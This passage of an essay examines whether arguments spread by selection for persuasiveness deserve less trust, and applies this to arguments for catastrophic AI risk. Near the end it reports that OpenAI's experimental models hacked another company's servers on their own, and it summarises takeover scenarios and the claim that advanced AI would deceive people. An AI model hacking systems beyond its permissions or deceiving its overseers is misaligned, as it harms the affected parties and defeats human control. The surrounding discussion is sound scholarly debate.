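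De Cruz doesn't think self-selection is a compelling reason for a philosopher of religion to change her views, since having a religious motive for entering the field doesn't show that she reasons badly. De Cruz does warn that specialists surrounded by people who agree with them may imagine a wider consensus than exists. A specialist may have excellent reasons for her belief, but the agreement of most of her colleagues should add little to her confidence.

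### When the insiders are right

Sound and unsound subjects can both end up with a core of believers who find outsiders' objections naive, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a case is weak. For example, most people who dislike number theory drop it at school, and almost everyone who studies it for ten years believes its theorems, but nobody takes this as a reason to doubt them.

People often leave because they have misunderstood something. Most of the students given the puzzle about Paul, Linda and John were sure of the wrong answer, and could have left still believing it. For a subject like general relativity, Trammell's imagined test of making randomly chosen people hear everything would mostly measure who could follow the mathematics. A better test would use people with the right training and no prior interest in the conclusion. Compulsory courses come close to providing such a group.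 Medical students have to learn how the kidney works whether or not the first lecture convinces them, so doubters dropping out explains much less of their agreement.

Noosphere89 adds that in some fields a few people are far more able than everyone else. So a small group with an extreme view may have seen something the rest have missed, or it may just be a self-selected group of people who found the arguments convincing, and outsiders will find it very hard to tell which.

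The philosopher Thomas Kelly, as De Cruz explains in *Religious Disagreement*, holds that a group's agreement supports a claim only if the claim's truth is part of the best explanation for the agreement. Most Belgians learned at school that their country became independent in 1830. Schools teach that date because it is correct, so the agreement counts even though Belgians didn't work the date out separately. In the five-step example, the filter would produce the same 80 per cent agreement whether the conclusion was true or false. In number theory, truth is part of the best explanation, since anyone who found an error in a standard proof could show it to the others.

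Believers can also point to how poor the criticism is. In another comment on Noosphere89's post, Raemon recalls being wary of the arguments for AI risk because clever people might have made a false conclusion sound convincing. Reading the critics, who often seemed not to understand the main points, helped change Raemon's mind over four years. Noosphere89 agrees that bad objections are some evidence for a case, but thinks this evidence is limited because the selection effect is so strong and hard to remove.

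How much a poor objection shows about a case depends on who made it. In the five-step example, a sceptic who left at the first step will have an objection that 80 per cent of people find poor, even if the case fails at step four. Her objection is almost no evidence about step four. An able critic's failure to find a flaw after working through the whole case is better evidence. Suppose such a critic would find a serious flaw 60 per cent of the time if the case were weak, and would seem to find one 10 per cent of the time if it were strong. If three of them, working separately, all find no serious flaw, that result is about eleven times as probable for a strong case as for a weak one. Such critics are scarce, because few people will spend months on an argument they already think is wrong unless someone pays them to.

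## How far should an argument's history of selection lower trust in it?

Suppose a critic spends months examining an argument and ends up convinced. She then learns that thousands of people had retold it and mostly kept the versions that convinced them. She has found no fault in any step and has learned nothing new about its subject from this history. Some philosophers think such a discovery should not change her confidence, while others think it can leave her with no justification for her belief.

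### Kahane's scheme

A debunking argument undermines a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form. Applied to cultural selection, it runs:

- Causal premise: people believe the claim because selection for persuasiveness made the arguments for it convincing.
- Epistemic premise: selection for persuasiveness is an off-track process, meaning one that produces beliefs without being sensitive to whether they are true.
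- Conclusion: their belief in the claim is unjustified.

The simplest example of a process that doesn't track the truth is a coin toss. Someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin may happen to be right, but she can't reasonably keep the belief once she realises how she formed it.

Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth, so finding one is not enough to establish the causal premise. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this doesn't cast doubt on relativity. Kahane therefore requires the off-track process to leave no room for anything that does track the truth. An explanation of a belief can also include a good reason for it. In an example from *You just believe that because* (White 2010), White thinks his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. Similarly, an argument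 against a reservoir may have spread partly because it was vivid and partly because several engineers had checked the seepage figures. The causal premise would then be false, even though selection was part of the argument's history.

People can also find good reasons for a belief after they come to hold it. Kahane mentions a speculation that Marx owed his views on alienation to a painful skin disease. Even if the disease gave him the idea, he may have later found good reasons for it and kept the belief because of them. Those reasons wouldn't make the belief more trustworthy if he had accepted only reasons that supported the conclusion he already wanted.

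The epistemic premise also needs support in each case, since selection sometimes favours true conclusions. Even if both premises hold, the claim may still be true, because debunking, as Kahane stresses, only undermines the reasons for believing it. Showing that the reservoir's opponents have no good reason to think it dangerous doesn't show that it is safe. Its supporters' confidence may also come from an argument about jobs that has been repeated just as often.

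Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why it is so hard to show that a belief is false from its origin. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one is no evidence against it. A belief's origin could show it to be false only if the process behind it were anti-reliable, producing false beliefs much more often than true ones. Someone who thought a claim 30 per cent likely, raised that to 80 per cent after hearing an argument, and then found the argument worthless should normally go back to 30 per cent, not to zero.

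### The genetic fallacy

Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany introduced the first public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry pointed this out when Western countries considered bans much later. But who first banned smoking has no bearing on whether smoke harms the people who breathe it.

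A debunking argument avoids the genetic fallacy if it challenges someone's reason for believing a claim instead of the claim itself. A claim's popularity is evidence for it only if its truth helps to explain that popularity, as Thomas Kelly's view of agreement implies. Klement argues that it is fair to answer an argument from popularity with a rival explanation of why the claim is popular. Selection for persuasiveness is one such explanation, and if it explains the popularity well, the argument from popularity fails.

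Kahane gives an example from philosophy. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and most philosophers take our reluctance to plug in as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. The philosopher Tim Mulgan notes that many undergraduates are not convinced, and that few of them are likely to reach graduate school. Philosophers therefore agree partly because unconvinced students drop out, so their agreement should count for less, though this doesn't change the strength of the thought experiment itself.

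Derek Parfit took a similar view of attitudes that evolution explains, such as caring less about past pain than future pain. He thought the explanation counted neither for nor against the attitude, except that it undermined the claim that an attitude must be justified because everyone has it. Kahane thinks this concedes too little. Some beliefs rest only on an intuition, and if a process that doesn't track the truth explains the intuition, nothing may be left to support the belief. Selection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt an argument that rests on an intuition, such as "surely this would be wrong", than one that rests on a measurement.

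### When the argument screens off its history

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for ignoring where an argument came from. He starts with an example about probability. Suppose a garden sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the path is slippery 90 per cent of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery path at 9 per cent. Once she knows the sprinkler is on, she should put it at 90 per cent, whether or not she also knows that it is night. The sprinkler screens off the night because night makes the path slippery only through the sprinkler.

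Yudkowsky thinks that arguments screen off authority in the same way. An expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to respond to good arguments. A listener who knows the whole argument already has what made the opinion worth hearing. The same should hold for an argument's history of selection:

P(claim is true | argument and its history) = P(claim is true | argument)

A proof stays valid no matter who spread it or why. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number would be as valid in a chain letter as it is in a textbook.

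The equation holds only if the listener knows enough to follow the argument and has heard all of it. Yudkowsky adds that nobody can completely stop relying on authority, because a good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and some steps depend on a feel for the subject that takes decades to acquire. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objects that listeners rarely meet these conditions outside a few technical fields, and that even people who seem to be giving a full technical case often present only a small fraction of what convinced them.

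Listeners also observe only how strong an argument seems to them, and selection for persuasiveness acts on how strong arguments seem. If they knew an argument's real strength, they could ignore its history, but finding it convincing isn't enough reason to do so. Apparent and real strength differ little for a short proof but can differ greatly for a forty-page case about the future of the economy.

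### What a partial check can miss

Arguments often depend on unstated premises. "His last dam leaked, so he shouldn't build one above a school" assumes that an engineer who made one mistake will make another like it, and that nobody will catch it. A parent who confirmed that the old dam leaked might think she had checked the whole argument. Selection could easily favour leaving such premises out, because a shorter argument is easier to remember and gives listeners less to object to.

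Vague words can hide a gap in the same way. Suppose an inspector calls a dam unsafe because it lacks a second overflow channel that the regulations require. Everyone agrees that nobody should build an unsafe dam above a school. Both statements are reasonable, but the inspector means that the dam breaks a rule, while everyone else means that it is likely to collapse. The argument works only if "unsafe" has the same meaning throughout. A word will survive many retellings if each listener can interpret it in whatever way makes the sentence true.

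The person checking an argument may also be unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses a pilot, Aisha, who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then realizes that she may be short of oxygen because she is flying so high. Oxygen shortage impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed, and pilots doing such calculations at that altitude get the right answer only half the time.

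Aisha's altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, so some philosophers think she should stay confident and dismiss the worry. Others think she should believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Neither view easily explains why it would be reckless of her to set off across the Pacific. The more natural verdict is that she should lose confidence, even though the sound calculation is still in front of her. If so, to be confident she needs both a sound argument and some reason to trust her own checking.

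The critic who learns about selection is in a milder version of Aisha's position. But thin air impairs all of Aisha's calculations alike, whereas selection favors the arguments most likely to persuade people like the critic. The critic's good record with ordinary arguments may therefore overstate how well she will judge this one. Klement describes a mathematician who trusts a surprising new proof because his past proofs have usually been right. That record should reassure him less if he produced this proof under great stress or pressure to publish.

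A reader can test her own judgement by reading the best cases for incompatible conclusions. The Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes doing this with ancient history and finding each contradictory theory practically proven. Since the theories couldn't all be right, the writer concluded that being convinced meant very little in that field and decided to accept what professors of archaeology think. A reader who finds serious flaws in every case but one has better grounds for trusting her judgement, provided she didn't start out favouring that one.

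### Omitted evidence

Even a reader who checks every statement in an argument can't check what it leaves out. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

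Yudkowsky answers that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. If he picked those three tosses before seeing any results, three heads are eight times as probable with a coin that favours heads as with one that favours tails, so the probability is 89 per cent. If he reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the probability drops to 6 per cent. Or he may report three heads whenever he has at least three. A coin that favours heads gives him enough 99.7 per cent of the time and a coin that favours tails 70 per cent of the time, so the probability is 59 per cent and his report, though true, is nearly worthless as evidence.

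Cultural selection often resembles the last of these rules, because most large subjects include a few striking facts that people can repeat in support of a conclusion, whether or not it is true. But a speaker who picks his own facts knows what he left out, and an opponent can question him about it. After many retellings, the people who make an argument may never have heard the evidence that earlier tellers dropped.

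Courts try to counter filtering by hearing two biased advocates, so that somebody has a motive to produce each piece of evidence. Public debate does this to some extent, but it works less well for dull facts, which both sides may forget, and for facts that help neither side, such as the poor quality of all the forecasts of water demand.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows her own side's best points already. She has no reason to suppose that she is missing evidence in her favour, so she should give the opponent's facts their normal weight. Someone who hears only one side of an unfamiliar dispute should be much more careful.

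### How search weakens the evidence

A long search for a convincing argument can greatly affect how far that argument should be trusted. Suppose an attempt to argue for a true claim has a 5 per cent chance of convincing a particular reader, and an attempt to argue for a false claim has a 1 per cent chance. If someone makes only one attempt and it convinces her, that result is five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 5). If she previously thought the claim as likely as not, she should now think it 83 per cent likely.

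Now suppose that a hundred people each make an attempt, and that she is bound to hear a convincing argument if any of them finds one. What she learns is that at least one attempt succeeded. With n attempts, the likelihood ratio is:

(1 − 0.95ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Attempts | Chance of at least one convincing argument if the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
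|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 4.2 | 81% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

After a hundred attempts, even a false claim will probably have a convincing argument, so she learns little from finding one, and after five hundred she learns almost nothing. The argument may be identical to one that would have raised her confidence to 83 per cent if a friend had thought of it on the first try.

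The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so one person's result doesn't change anyone else's chances, but real attempts affect each other. If the hundred people were mostly repeating ten original arguments, there were in effect only ten attempts, and the ratio is 4.2. But people also build on earlier versions, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. If this doubled the chances to 10 per cent for true claims and 2 per cent for false ones, the ratio after a hundred attempts would fall to about 1.15.

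As with the coin, the result also depends on how the argument reached her. If she had picked one of the hundred attempts at random and found it convincing, the ratio would still be 5, however many other attempts there were. It falls to 1.6 because other people passed the argument on to her for being convincing.

She can recover some of the lost information by asking how many good arguments the search produced. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay about filtered evidence, a reader called g recommends comparing a one-sided case with what an equally skilled advocate would have found if the evidence were evenly balanced. In the example, a hundred attempts should produce about five convincing arguments if the claim is true and one if it is false. If she knows that the search produced exactly one, that result is about twelve times as probable if the claim is false. Two are 2.3 times as probable if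 it is false. Three are about 2.3 times as probable if it is true, and five are about 62 times as probable. The five would have to be separate arguments, not different wordings of the same one.

Better checking makes far more difference than counting the attempts. Suppose the reader checks so strictly that only one in 100,000 attempts to argue for a false claim gets past her, while 5 per cent of attempts to argue for a true claim still do. After a hundred attempts, the likelihood ratio is almost 1,000. The history of a search matters to the extent that a bad argument could have passed the check, which is why mathematicians needn't worry about how many people looked for a proof before someone found one.

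### Does this prove too much?

People learn nearly everything they know about history, science and distant places from others, who repeated some things and forgot the rest. If a history of selection undermined every belief that has one, we could trust very few of our beliefs. Kahane asks where the debunking should stop. The philosopher Peter Singer suggests that common views about abortion and euthanasia may be a legacy of two thousand years of Christianity. But Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have regarded Singer's own utilitarianism as a legacy of the same religion.

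The idea that persuasive arguments may owe their appeal to selection has itself spread by persuading people. It is easy to remember, makes those who hold it feel shrewd, and lets them explain away almost any opinion they dislike. If a history of selection for persuasiveness is enough to discredit every argument, it discredits this one too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar puzzle about Aisha's case. Suppose Sam follows the rule that he should lose confidence in a belief whenever he has reason to doubt the reasoning behind it. He then finds reason to doubt his reasoning about the rule itself. If he gives up the rule, he also gives up his reason for abandoning it, so it seems he should take it back, and the cycle starts again. The philosopher Adam Elga would exempt such basic rules from doubt. David Christensen thinks a rule like this can still be right for someone who has good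 reason to doubt it. Neither proposal is fully satisfying, but a rule that is awkward to apply to itself can still work well for questions like Aisha's about fuel.

Reliabilism answers the question more directly. As Klement explains, it holds that a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. Some ways of spreading beliefs are reliable and others aren't, so knowing that a belief spread from person to person isn't enough to tell whether it is justified. A traveller may learn the time of a train from a neighbour, who heard it from a guard. This process is reliable because people who miss trains soon stop repeating the wrong times. Selection among chain letters had no comparable check on whether the luck they promised was real.

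Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, reaches a similar position by a different argument. She starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford mostly accepted a distinction about meaning that those from Harvard mostly rejected, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, since his choice of university was no reason to think the distinction sound. Ronald Dworkin answered such worries by saying that someone with good reasons for his beliefs can count his upbringing as luck.

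Vavova thinks this answer would excuse too much. A man who learns that a hypnotist made him believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, not conclude that he was lucky to meet a hypnotist who gave him a true belief. But every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it, so the influence alone can't be a reason for doubt. She thinks it should lower confidence when it is evidence of error. An argument's history may be such evidence if the people who retold it kept whatever sounded best, but not if they would have noticed a mistake.

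The selection thesis partly meets this standard. Anyone can redo the arithmetic and inspect VanArsdale's dated chain letters and the measurements of violin sound holes. But the further claim that selection explains why people hold a particular political or philosophical view usually rests on a plausible story. Such stories are easy to make up and hard to test, and people mostly tell them about their opponents, so they deserve the same suspicion as the arguments they are meant to debunk.

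### Where the reliabilist answer runs out

To judge whether a process is reliable, we first have to specify the process, and Klement notes that reliabilists have trouble doing this. Suppose an engineer accepts a colleague's argument that a new kind of concrete will last two hundred years. The process could be conversation in general, conversation between engineers, or conversation between engineers about how materials will behave a century or more from now. The first may have a middling record and the second a very good one, while the third has hardly any record, and nothing in reliabilism settles which of them we should use.

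"Off-track" can also mean more than one thing. Rebus Community's *Debunking Arguments against Theistic Belief* separates unreliable processes, which produce many false beliefs, from insensitive ones, which are not properly connected to the facts. A sensitive belief is one the person would not hold if it were false. A reliable process can still produce insensitive beliefs. A village that repeats every warning about the local mushrooms, and has mostly heard warnings about poisonous ones, will usually be right. But it would also repeat a warning about a harmless mushroom, so its belief about any particular mushroom may be insensitive. Whether that is enough to undermine the belief is open to dispute.

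Another problem is that we have to use other beliefs to check whether a process is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston argued that anyone who defends the reliability of the senses will have to rely on the senses if challenged for long enough. This is harmless for most purposes. For example, we can test rumours against official records without first proving that eyesight works. It becomes serious when the only people able to judge a process have been through it themselves, as when everyone who knows a long argument well learned it from the same community.

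According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Vavova and Christensen distinguish a strict rule, that people need good independent reason to trust a belief, from a looser one, that they must give it up only when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. The strict rule leads to scepticism about nearly everything, because setting aside whole areas of belief leaves little to judge by. The looser rule avoids this, but it is lenient towards subjects in which mistakes never come to light. Someone forecasting the next century, for example, may have no independent evidence of error only because nobody has been able to check the forecast yet.

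Neither rule requires an all-or-nothing verdict. Kahane suggests that if we can roughly estimate how much an off-track process influenced different beliefs, we should lower our confidence in proportion. The estimate will often be little better than a guess. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes grey cases, in which learning about a belief's origins is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi thinks it can still be a reason to investigate further. The critic who spent months on the argument could start by asking someone who rejects it which facts its supporters never mention.

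## Have arguments for grave AI risk been selected for persuasiveness?

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he distrusted the highest estimates of the danger from advanced AI, such as an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. One reason he gave was that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing convincing arguments for the danger, while no community had worked as hard to find arguments against it.

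If Sempere is right, someone who reads everything about AI risk will find more good arguments that the danger is grave than that it isn't, even if the danger is small. A colleague in his forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, the defense of Christianity by argument. Many apologists feel that they win every debate, because they have answered the common objections and their opponents have never read the answers. But far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so the apologists' case would look stronger than it is whether or not God exists.

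The same colleague gave the counterexample of defenders of evolution, who built up a similar stock of answers to creationists and were right. A lopsided supply of arguments therefore doesn't show that the favoured conclusion is false, though it makes winning the arguments weaker evidence than the winners tend to think.

Sempere had also heard advocates say that every newcomer has a different reason for rejecting the case, and that they can persuade each one individually. This could happen even if the newcomers were right as a group. Suppose twenty newcomers each have a different objection, and each objection alone should lower the odds of catastrophe by a tenth. An advocate who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50 per cent can honestly tell each of them that the objection hardly matters, because it only lowers the probability to 47 per cent. If the objections are independent, all twenty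 together lower it to 11 per cent. Sceptics who dismiss the reasons for worry one at a time can make the same mistake.

Sempere estimated the chance of doom at around 10 per cent. He saw the selection of arguments for persuasiveness as a reason to distrust claims that doom was nearly certain, but he still thought the danger was important.

### How hard has the other side looked?

Someone who worked in research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that selection was real but minor. They said sceptics might even have put more effort into finding arguments overall, though it was shallower, since people who want to win an argument at the office look for different points from people who work on the question full time. They added that the debate is decades old, so even if one side had ten times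 as many people looking for arguments, that would matter less in finding the thousandth argument than in finding the tenth.

Whether this reply works depends on how hard the missing arguments are to find. Suppose there are twenty important reasons for worry and twenty for calm, and a year of one person's work has a 1 per cent chance of uncovering any particular one. After a thousand years of work on reasons for worry and a hundred on reasons for calm, people would have found practically all the reasons for worry and about thirteen of the reasons for calm. With ten times as much work on both sides, they would have found practically all forty. But if the chance is only 0.1 per cent a year, the original amounts of work would uncover about thirteen reasons for worry and two for calm. Shallow effort is most likely to miss the arguments that take a specialist years to work out.

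There was some evidence in 2020 that the classic arguments for AI risk had received little scrutiny given their importance. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, report that very few sceptical experts had gone through the case point by point and written down where they disagreed. They thought that Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had graduated four years earlier, had probably examined the arguments as carefully as almost anyone in the world.

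The MIRI employee also argued that social pressure outside the community mostly discourages belief in grave AI risk. The idea of machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction, and machine learning researchers, who far outnumber people working on AI risk, have financial and social reasons to deny that their field is dangerous. MIRI was founded to bring about advanced AI as fast as possible. According to the employee, its first big donor, Peter Thiel, liked its optimism and stopped giving within a few years because it had become too gloomy. If so, MIRI's founders probably didn't adopt their view for money. But this is weaker evidence about which of their arguments other people went on to repeat.

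Sempere remarked that nobody worked for a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". The employee pointed to a published list of their own reasons for being less worried, and warned that nobody could ever convince critics who discount anyone arguing mostly for the danger as one-sided and decide that anyone who gives both sides equal space can't really be worried. The warning is fair, but Sempere wasn't accusing anyone of hiding evidence. He said the Middle Ages produced so many proofs of God without anyone having to conspire.

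Social pressure can also favour middling probabilities. The employee thought that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much of the work on AI safety, had an incentive to give them. The movement's leaders were worried, so a very low number looked careless, and one as high as MIRI's looked eccentric. One of Sempere's readers asked why so many people settle on 5 per cent instead of one in a thousand, and suspected that they use the figure to mean "can't rule it out". If so, agreement on a number like 5 per cent is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it appears.

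### An idea that captures clever people

In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, Maciej Cegłowski suggests that clever people are especially vulnerable to the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Many believers are extremely clever and can out-argue almost anyone. He asks whether their arguments are right or whether superintelligence is just a "memetic hazard", an idea that clever people are prone to adopt and then argue for persuasively.

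Cegłowski imagines visitors who make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming. Someone taking the inside view would consider their arguments, while someone taking the outside view would notice that they wear strange robes, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult. From the outside, he says, AI risk looks like a religion, with an all-powerful being, the promise of immortality, a feeling of urgency and a need for donations. He adds that enthusiasts gain credibility by holding outlandish ideas, because these show the courage to follow an argument to its end.

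This last point describes a real mechanism of selection, since people would repeat extreme versions of the arguments to gain standing. However, the MIRI employee reports that the respectable position in effective altruism was moderate. Both accounts are impressions from people who have a side in the dispute, and each may be true of a different social circle.

The likeness to religion is weak evidence, because a correct warning of a huge danger would also be urgent and come with requests for money. Cegłowski's own talk opens with another case of very clever people fearing the end of the world on theoretical grounds. Physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and they calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski notes that they could trust the calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas our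 understanding of minds is closer to alchemy. But if our understanding is that poor, nobody can do a similar calculation to show that AI is safe.

A general appetite for the apocalypse doesn't by itself explain why people find arguments for grave AI risk persuasive. From about the 1860s, trains, mass production and electric light rapidly changed life in cities. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no fear of a technological apocalypse in that period, apart from the loosely similar worry that coal would run out. If people were always ready to believe that new machines would destroy them, we would expect them to have believed it then.

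Cegłowski also argues against the danger on its merits. He says that Stephen Hawking, though far more intelligent than a cat, could not have talked one into a carrier. The example is vivid and easy to retell, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated it almost ten years later, along with Cegłowski's comparison of AI risk to string theory. In 2016 he had said that both were inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology", but Boing Boing's quotation stops just before those words, which makes a remark about 2016 read as a permanent claim. The dam story lost its qualifications in the same way. The omission mattered because, a month after the article appeared, OpenAI's experimental models hacked another company's servers on their own, so people could by then observe at least some of the behaviour in question.

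### A self-sustaining story?

In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), a writer known as Valentine, who joined the community around these ideas in 2011, offers a psychological explanation. Valentine compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch for ever, and suggests that many of the people involved may carry some distress from infancy that they can't recognise. Describing a horrifying future lets them express it, and they briefly feel heard when others agree. Since this doesn't relieve the distress, they have to describe something worse. In such a group, the most frightening versions of an argument would spread best.

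Valentine accepts that AI may still be a real danger, and that if the explanation is wrong, that would be hard to show. Some people recognise themselves in it, while others say they feel no such terror and still expect AI to wipe out humanity. Their denials can't refute Valentine, who thinks that people with this distress can't see it. A psychoanalyst who explains disagreement as resistance is protected from criticism in the same way.

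As a check, Valentine proposed that people should stop and reconsider if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025 but they are still describing it as ever more dire. The first person to reply objected that most people they knew with short forecasts expected the critical period between 2032 and 2037, so a quiet 2028 would surprise few of them. A fairer test would be to follow individuals and see whether each one keeps pushing back their predicted year as it approaches.

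The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related complaint in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), where he asks why people who expect disaster don't bet on falling markets. They could profit from the first signs of trouble, even if money would be useless after the end of the world. At a conference in Berkeley, many of them insisted to him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because advanced AI would be so good at deception. An argument that predicts no warning signs has an advantage in spreading, because the people who repeat it aren't proved wrong when no signs appear.

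Even so, time passing safely is some evidence against a disaster that gives no warning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity within ten years, with every moment in that period equally likely, and that if it doesn't, it never will. If five years pass safely, she should lower her estimate to 33 per cent. She can avoid this only by postponing the end of the ten-year period, which Valentine suspects people of doing. On other versions of the case, there would be warnings. Garfinkel, for example, thinks that if AI develops gradually, people will probably see small failures before disastrous ones.

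People may also enjoy knowing about a danger that others have missed. That appeal should fade as the idea becomes familiar, so it explains the first few thousand believers better than it explains a large public. A very high estimate of doom might even be comforting, because it ends uncertainty and excuses people from ordinary duties. Valentine has heard people say that there is no point in saving for retirement, but has also heard them ask whether it is ethical to have children, and describes a good deal of exhaustion and burnout. A middling estimate would probably serve people better if they wanted comfort.

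Incentives can affect how widely an argument spreads without making it more convincing. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* argues that even people who know a lot about AI have incentives to warn of human extinction. Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction?* (2026) adds that the heads of AI companies magnify public fear, because they are often the first to point out the grave dangers of their own work. When Sam Altman of OpenAI warns of disaster, newspapers will report it whether his reasons are good or bad, so his warning reaches far more people than a better argument from somebody unknown.

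### Changing arguments, unchanged conclusion

If a community had kept whichever arguments convinced people, we would expect it to replace arguments that stopped being convincing but keep their conclusion. Something like this had happened by 2020. The classic argument for grave AI risk came from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In many versions, a single AI system suddenly becomes overwhelmingly capable and pursues a goal that its makers failed to specify properly.

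Garfinkel at first found the classic arguments quite convincing but later came to doubt them. They relied on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and on simple thought experiments. It wasn't clear why one system would improve so abruptly. The difficulty of writing down what people want also doesn't show that machines can't learn it, since machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters without anyone specifying exactly how.

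One of Garfinkel's objections shows how a persuasive argument can leave out a premise it needs. Some arguments say that most of the goals an intelligent system could have would lead it to do harm, so the systems people build will probably be harmful. Garfinkel replies that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With ten windows that can each be open or shut, 1,023 of the 1,024 arrangements have at least one open. Aeroplanes still fly with their windows shut, because nobody picks the arrangement at random. The argument needs a further premise about how people select the goals of AI systems, and a listener could easily accept that premise without noticing. Garfinkel's reply doesn't show that AI will be safe, since AI developers may have much less control over goals than engineers have over windows.

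Some newer arguments seemed more plausible to Garfinkel, but many of them consisted of little more than a couple of blog posts from the past year. If the whole case had depended on those posts, he would not have felt comfortable asking people to give millions of dollars or change careers. Lempel and colleagues stress that he still wanted AI safety research to keep growing, because it was neglected and had at least plausible ways to help.

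Learning can look the same to an observer as selection for persuasiveness, because in both cases people may keep a conclusion while changing their arguments for it. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors to wash their hands because he thought they were carrying particles from corpses to women in labour. Later doctors replaced his explanation with germs and kept the advice. People who keep a conclusion while improving their reasons for it may have been right from the start, for roughly the right reasons.

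People who were convinced by an argument should become less confident when they give it up. Suppose someone would put the risk at 10 per cent without the classic argument and at 40 per cent with it. When she gives the argument up, she should go back to 10 per cent, and she should return to 40 only if she finds a new argument that is just as strong. If a whole community replaced its main argument and its estimates never fell, the old argument probably wasn't what had convinced them. On the other hand, MIRI's early change from hope to alarm shows that at least some of these people have reversed a conclusion against their own interests.

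Sempere and the MIRI employee also disagreed about what to conclude from the success of deep learning, in which engineers train a system on large amounts of data instead of writing out its rules. Sempere became less worried, because the early arguments were about a very different kind of machine and he wasn't sure which of them still applied. The employee became more worried, because even the engineers don't understand what goes on inside such a system. Either could be right, but people can easily interpret any news as support for what they already believe. Their reactions would be better evidence if they had said in advance which developments would make them less afraid.

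### Ten arguments, or fewer?

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts published a list of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence. The first is that people will build highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and that these systems will gain the power to pursue those goals. Another is that AI will be like a second species, dominating humans as humans dominate other animals. In two more, people lose control, either because AI makes better decisions or because events move too fast. Others concern new weapons, systems nobody understands, destructive competition, and people who use AI to impose a future that most would hate. The last two are that anything with large effects brings large risks, and that the median expert in several groups gives extinction or something similar a chance of between 0.4 and 5 per cent.

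There are so many arguments for grave AI risk that almost any listener can find one that suits them. Someone who worries about weapons and someone who worries about corporate competition can reach the same conclusion through different arguments. Selection for persuasiveness would produce this variety, but so would a real danger with several causes.

The combined strength of ten arguments depends on how closely they are related. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of being right. If they are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is right. Now suppose all ten need the same premise, perhaps that AI will soon far surpass human ability, and that this premise has a 20 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each argument independently has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Each still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one is right falls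 to 20 per cent. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that its arguments often don't use independent evidence or describe separate scenarios.

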